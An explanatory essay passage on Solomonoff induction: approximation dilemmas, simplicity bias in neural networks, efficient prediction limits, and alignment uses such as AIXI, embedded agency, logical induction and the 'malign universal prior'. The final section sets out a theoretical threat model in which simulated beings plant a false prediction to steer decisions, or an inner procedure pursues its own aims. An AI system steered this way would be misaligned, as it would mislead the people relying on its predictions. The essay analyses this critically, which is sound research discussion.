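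This reply doesn't settle what to predict for the next symbol, since for any finite stretch of data some machines still give different predictions. It also conflicts with the usual reply to uncomputability, that people can use computable approximations, because those approximations need not converge with one another. The philosopher Sven Neth presented this conflict as a dilemma in 2023, building on Sterkenburg's observation that the approximations can fail to converge.

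Versions of Solomonoff's rule converge because each dominates the others, but computable predictors cannot all dominate one another. By Putnam's argument, each computable predictor gives some computable sequence a probability that shrinks to zero, while another computable predictor may learn that sequence easily.

For example, suppose one predictor is Laplace's rule and another is a mixture that gives a weight of 1023/1024 to Laplace's rule and 1/1024 to the program that prints 101010…. After twenty alternating symbols, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, while the mixture gives it more than 99.9%. If the alternation continues, the mixture becomes nearly certain of every symbol while Laplace's rule stays close to 1/2, so their predictions never converge.

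Defending Solomonoff induction by appeal to convergence requires priors that nobody can compute. If a defender relies on approximations instead, the choice of machine may permanently affect the predictions. Even agreeing on a machine would not guarantee that predictions agree, because two ways of cutting off the search for programs can also produce predictors that never agree.

One way to make the approximations converge is to accept only those that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But all of them would then rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That is a stronger inductive assumption than computability, and Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

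Another reply is that the uncomputable prior represents what someone really believes, and the approximations are only tools for working out its consequences. Astronomers, for example, use approximate calculations without believing that gravity is approximate. But astronomers can usually bound the error in their calculations, and nobody can do this in general for Solomonoff's predictions. It is also unclear what would make it true that a person or a computer had a particular uncomputable prior if everything they did followed from a computable one. The dilemma therefore defeats the claim that Solomonoff found a universal prior that people can use, though particular approximations may still predict well.

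### Do neural networks approximate the rule?

The most successful predictors today are neural networks, and some researchers think Solomonoff's rule helps explain why they work. A large language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and its basic training reduces log loss, the measure used in Solomonoff's bounds. Young treats such models as approximations of the rule and cites experiments in which transformers, the networks behind most language models, outperformed other networks on data generated by a universal Turing machine.

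The best evidence that networks tend to compute simple functions comes from a much smaller system. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that take seven bits as input and answer 0 or 1. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten its list of 128 answers.

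The probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is this measure of the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, nearly all functions picked directly at random would be complex.

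To test whether this preference helps with learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. On simple target functions, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one, but both did badly on very complex targets. Tests on two standard image datasets showed a similar pattern, although those networks were too large for the full analysis.

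The errors probably came from the change in the networks' preference for simplicity, rather than from any effect of the wider parameter range on how training works. The researchers predicted quite accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining each network's preference before training with how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

Mingard and colleagues call the link to Solomonoff induction an interesting direction to explore. Sterkenburg objects that it is almost uninformative to call a network an approximation of Solomonoff's rule, because every computable predictor is one. For any such predictor, one can design a universal machine that, within a given limit on computation, runs only that predictor's program. Laplace's rule therefore counts as an approximation, and so does a rule that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. Sterkenburg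 also thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether so much math was needed to reach it.

The objection does not count against the experiment. Mingard and colleagues chose a particular compression method, and their networks could have failed to favor the functions that it compresses well. But the finding is informative because they chose a specific method, and it would be just as informative if nobody had defined M. It identifies an inductive bias in the networks, and researchers can then ask which kinds of data suit that bias.

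*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) draws a more precise connection in the other direction, from the rule to statistical models with continuously adjustable parameters. A Bayesian who uses such a model averages the probability of the data over all parameter values. This average is called the evidence. M is a sum over separate programs, so it is not obvious that it covers an average over continuous parameters.

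Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that uses random input bits to choose a small region of the parameter space, generates a data item using the parameters at the region's centre, then narrows the region and repeats. By step t, the region is so small that rounding to its centre changes the logarithm of the item's probability by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the data continue, so the program's probability for the data is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence. Since M dominates this program, M's probability for the data is at least a fixed fraction of the evidence.

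For independent data, and under some technical conditions, this means that M's total log loss is at most the loss of the model's best parameters, plus λ log n and smaller terms, where n is the number of data items. The learning coefficient λ measures the model's effective complexity. In ordinary statistical models it is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much smaller, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

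Solomonoff's rule predicts at least as well as a Bayesian who averages over all the settings of a given network, up to a constant that depends on the length of the model's description. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the rule's loss. The rule could do far better than the network, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained network approximates the rule well.

### What could an efficient version learn?

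A computer can run a version of Solomonoff's rule limited to programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, but trying all of them would still take far too long. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey what researchers know about running such a version efficiently.

One theorem concerns sequences produced by a short program that may use random numbers and runs within a time limit. If an efficient algorithm could estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time, then another efficient algorithm could predict these sequences, with probabilities close to the true ones at most positions. This second algorithm would need much more data than the ideal rule. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, with an allowed error of 0.1 in the probabilities at 90% of positions, the ideal rule needs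 around a million symbols and the efficient algorithm around 10^14, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in both cases. Whether anyone can close this gap is an open problem.

The larger obstacle is cryptography. Modern encryption relies on short, fast programs whose output looks random to anyone without the key. An efficient predictor that could learn every short, fast program could tell this output from noise. Goldberg and colleagues explain that secure cryptography rules out such a predictor, and with it the efficient estimates of program length that the theorem assumes.

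Most computer scientists believe that secure cryptography is possible, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even the time-limited version of Solomonoff's rule is out of practical reach. The success of neural networks is consistent with this, because a network can predict ordinary text and images very well without being able to predict the output of a good cipher. Nobody has shown that neural networks can learn every short, fast program.

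## What have AI alignment researchers used Solomonoff induction for?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Nobody can run Solomonoff's rule, but many alignment researchers treat it as a definition of perfect prediction. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, on the online forum LessWrong, calls it "a general theoretical ideal". An AI system far more capable than people might come close to this ideal, so researchers study the ideal for hints about how such a system would behave and where it would go wrong.

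### A standard for everyday reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced many LessWrong readers to the rule. His *Occam's Razor* (2007) compares two explanations of lightning, Maxwell's equations (the laws of electricity and magnetism) and an angry god who throws the bolt. A program that simulates the equations is far shorter than one that simulates a mind capable of anger. The equations take a long time to teach, while Norse villagers could state the god explanation in one sentence, but that sentence is short only because speaker and listener both know what anger is.

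Program length also shows when an explanation explains nothing. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed it to land in exactly this way gives the result a probability of 1, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives it 1/64. But the program for the first hypothesis needs about six extra bits to store the outcomes, which lowers its prior weight by a factor of about 64, so the two effects cancel.

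The objection to this standard is that it depends on the choice of language. A commenter on *Occam's Razor* argued that the Norse would have done badly with a prior based on Turing machines, because their own language contained useful assumptions about their surroundings. People and animals caused many of the things they saw, so an angry agent was a reasonable guess. Yudkowsky's essay relies on the invariance theorem, but that theorem sets no limit on how far two languages can differ. This hardly matters for lightning, since only a very odd machine would make a mind shorter to specify than Maxwell's equations. The difference in length between two serious scientific theories may be much smaller, and the choice of machine could then determine which is shorter. Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists whether complexity is objective as an unresolved question.

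Some LessWrong readers have written that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of induction, but Yudkowsky's own reply to Hume doesn't depend on it. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Yudkowsky, 2008) admits that Bayesian updating alone does not solve the problem, and gives an example in which the same evidence supports opposite bets, depending on the prior. Someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If the urn's maker chose the proportion of red at random, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, the probability is 7/11.

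Yudkowsky answers the problem by using induction to examine induction. We expect the future to resemble the past because this expectation has worked before, and we can check it, like any other belief, with the best reasoning we have. Yudkowsky grants that this reasoning goes in a loop, but denies that it is as worthless as a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" followed by a false mass for helium. Nothing connects the paper to helium atoms, whereas natural selection would have eliminated brains that were completely unsuited to reasoning about their surroundings.

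Our knowledge of natural selection comes from past observation, so this defence assumes what Hume questioned. Yudkowsky imagines beings who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. Asked why they keep a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. Their circular reasoning supports itself as well as ours does. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument could persuade a mind that lacked our starting assumptions, and holds that we have no alternative to using the minds we have. That is a sensible policy, but it abandons Hume's demand for a non-circular argument. On Yudkowsky's view, we can examine the preference for short programs, whereas Solomonoff's formula fixes it before any data arrive.

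### An ideal agent that never tests its beliefs

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action in 2000 with AIXI, an idealised agent. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its possible environments are programs that take its actions as input and give probabilities for what it receives. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives simpler environments more weight, and updates the weights on its history. It then picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, counting distant rewards for less. AIXI gives alignment researchers a precise model of a very capable agent without their having to know how to build one.

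Hutter had proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that these results mean little until someone chooses a reference machine. Their main example is a "dogmatic prior", which can be designed to make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour.

Suppose the rule is to press the left button forever. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent presses left, but gives zero reward forever once the agent presses anything else. Their new prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, for some small ε. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic environment gets 99.01% of the total weight and the ordinary mixture gets 0.99%. The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps some weight.

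While AIXI presses left, both parts of the prior give the same probability to everything it observes, so updating never changes their weights of 99.01% for the dogmatic environment and 0.99% for the ordinary mixture. On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward at every step, pressing right is worth 0 in the dogmatic environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. If the left button gives an average reward of 0.02, AIXI will press it forever, even if the right button would have given 1 every time.

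Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not protect AIXI from a bad prior. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of errors. AIXI, however, learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids. If its prior makes it almost certain that bread is poisonous, it may never eat bread and find out that it is safe. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is a reference machine with which AIXI earns almost exactly the same reward as an agent that follows that policy.

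The result also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition if it and the test use the same reference machine, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different ones.

One remedy is to make the agent try some actions that look bad. This works in the example, since a single reward after pressing right would rule out the dogmatic environment. But some actions really are fatal, and an agent that tries everything will try those too. Defenders of AIXI therefore regard its caution as reasonable, and point out that a teacher can supply the missing evidence by showing it a history in which someone pressed right. The first remedy needs a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and the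 second needs a teacher who already knows the answer, neither of which the universal prior provides.

### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI also stands outside its environment. It sends actions and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can change how it computes. A real AI system runs on hardware that can be damaged, copied or inspected. Researchers at MIRI have used AIXI mainly as a contrast to such systems. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare an agent like AIXI to a person playing a video game, who is separate from the game and larger than anything in it. They then ask how an agent that is part of the game could reason.

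Such an agent cannot hold a complete model of its world. The model would have to include the agent's own memory, which contains the model, and a small part of the world cannot store an exact copy of the whole. This matters for Solomonoff's theorem, which requires the true source to be one of the hypotheses. AIXI considers only environments that programs can compute or approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses generally exclude any world that contains AIXI. A time-limited version has the same problem, because checking every program up to the limit takes longer than the limit allows. The standard example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer because none of its hypotheses treats that computer as itself.

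Two agents that try to predict each other face a similar problem. If one can work out what the other predicts and do the opposite, Putnam's diagonal argument applies again. In 2015, MIRI researchers and colleagues addressed this with reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer whether a program will print a 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the same oracle. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2, and prints a 1 only if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it says yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. However, no computer can implement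 the oracle exactly, so it deals with self-reference but not with the limits on computing power.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, deals with those limits more directly. Solomonoff's rule requires knowing what every program will print, but a real reasoner must often guess the result of a calculation before finishing it. The paper's method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's probability. Each day a theorem prover adds new results. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

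For example, consider a long list of claims that particular distant digits of π are 7s, and suppose about one in ten is true. If shares in these claims stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them at a profit. So the prices must approach 10 cents, unless an efficient program can find a pattern in the digits.

Unlike Solomonoff's rule, this method is computable. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that the market's daily prices fail to predict, but computing that sequence requires running the market, which is too slow for the traders that the guarantee covers. The method achieves this through a weaker guarantee, which covers only efficient traders and sets no useful limit on how long learning takes. It is also far too slow for practical use. The traders need starting budgets, which act much like prior weights, so the question of what justifies a prior remains.

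Some researchers think MIRI gave up on AIXI too soon. In the essay sequence *AIXI Agent Foundations*, Cole Wyeth argues that the theory of AIXI should be the central framework for agent foundations research, and that critics should state its supposed failures as theorems. Wyeth expects that many of these failures can be repaired within the theory or do not arise in practice. In 2025 the sequence took up the standard criticisms, including that AIXI ignores embeddedness, the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Wyeth replies that people thought of their minds as separate from the physical world for thousands of years and still discovered neuroscience, perhaps because evolution covered the dangerous cases with devices such as pain. Wyeth adds that the usual training of large language models does nothing about embeddedness either, yet many people expect agents built on those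 models to reach general intelligence.

An agent that feels pain when its casing is dented can learn to keep away from anvils, but it cannot learn from an anvil that destroys it. To avoid that anvil, it must generalise from lesser injuries or rely on a precaution that its designers added. An imperfect agent could therefore survive without a full theory of embeddedness, but this does not make AIXI an accurate description of such an agent.

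### Could a universal prior be dangerous?

The most disputed argument in this literature is that relying on the universal prior would give someone else influence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in a 2016 blog post, and later called the post "pretty unclear" in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in more detail.

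Suppose a government uses Solomonoff's rule to predict what a camera will record, and bases an important decision on the result. The rule ignores how long programs run, so the programs it considers include very short ones that simulate a universe. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule, needs only a few bytes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough for the Game of Life's rule, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and a way to read off the output, such as checking one cell at regular intervals.

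The inhabitants of that universe could work out that whatever they write in that cell is the output of a short program. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could simulate them, find our camera, and write out exactly what it has recorded. Their program would then fit all the data. At the moment of the decision, they could write a false continuation, chosen to make the government do what they want.

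For this to matter, their program must compete with the one that describes our physics and then locates the camera. Specifying that location may take many bits. The inhabitants have an advantage because they would target only places where someone uses the universal prior for something important. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough. Ignoring the rest makes their predictions 10^9 to 10^12 times more concentrated on cases like ours, which is worth 30 to 40 bits of program length. Whether that is enough is unknown, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that describes our physics and locates the camera.

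Solomonoff's theorem does not rule this out. If the simulators' program has 99.9% of the weight when it makes a false prediction, the rule still gives the truth a probability of about 0.1%. The resulting log loss is about 10 bits, well within the theorem's bound for a complicated source, and the error eliminates the program. But the simulators need only that one error to do the damage, because they choose when it happens.

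One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, just as the program that printed twenty 1s and then a 0 was longer than the one that printed only 1s. Xu replies that the switch adds nothing to the program's length because it follows from the plans of beings who evolve inside the simulation. Another objection is that many civilisations would push the predictions in different directions and cancel one another out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that the simplest civilisation might dominate, or that a hundred equal rivals could each accept a 1% chance of having all the influence.

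In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute the comparison of program lengths. Whatever method the simulators use to pick important worlds, a program could use it directly, without simulating anybody. Cohen and Hutter claim that this direct program is much simpler, and it contains nobody with a reason to lie. The simulators' program also has to specify the camera's location, so it saves no length there. Cohen and Hutter's argument is weakest in claiming that the direct program is simpler. That program needs a definition of an "important" world, whereas the simulators' program only needs simple physics from which beings with such a concept evolve. They give reasons to doubt that evolved beings would carry out a scheme that takes so many resources and can't be verified, but they do not calculate either program's length.

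They add that if the simulators really were the simpler explanation, we should believe that a demon has been feeding us our observations. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. We know that anyone who reasons about the universe is part of it, so we are not surprised to be looking out from an inhabited planet instead of the inside of a star. Solomonoff's rule does not include this knowledge, so a program must be longer to specify an observer. Much of that extra length is unnecessary if the program describes a civilisation that simulates only decision-makers.

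Wyeth had previously rejected the argument and now finds it plausible, but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. The argument requires another universe that is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early, has enormous computing power, and contains beings who care about influencing universes they will never visit. The hypothesis also loses weight as our observations continue without interference, though perhaps slowly. The blogger nostalgebraist raised another difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The simulators live in a computable universe, so they cannot compute the universal prior and can only approximate the predictions they hope to manipulate. They may not need exact values, but having to approximate makes it harder to know what they would do.

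Penalising slow programs would count against those that simulate a universe, since that takes an immense number of steps. Xu reports an argument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that this may not be enough, because a fast program can still search for and run another procedure, which may have aims of its own.

The problem may extend to real AI systems, even though they use approximations and cannot simulate universes. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. A review posted under Xu's essay agrees, and says the problem affects any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and judges them only by its own observations. Such a system would not need to run the simulation, because it could infer from general principles that simulators are likely and guess what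 they want. In the discussion that followed, a commenter doubted that anyone should be 95% confident in such a chain of speculation. An AI system with the same doubts would give the simulators little influence, but the universal prior makes no separate adjustment for doubt about an argument. It depends only on the lengths of programs, which nobody can calculate in this case.
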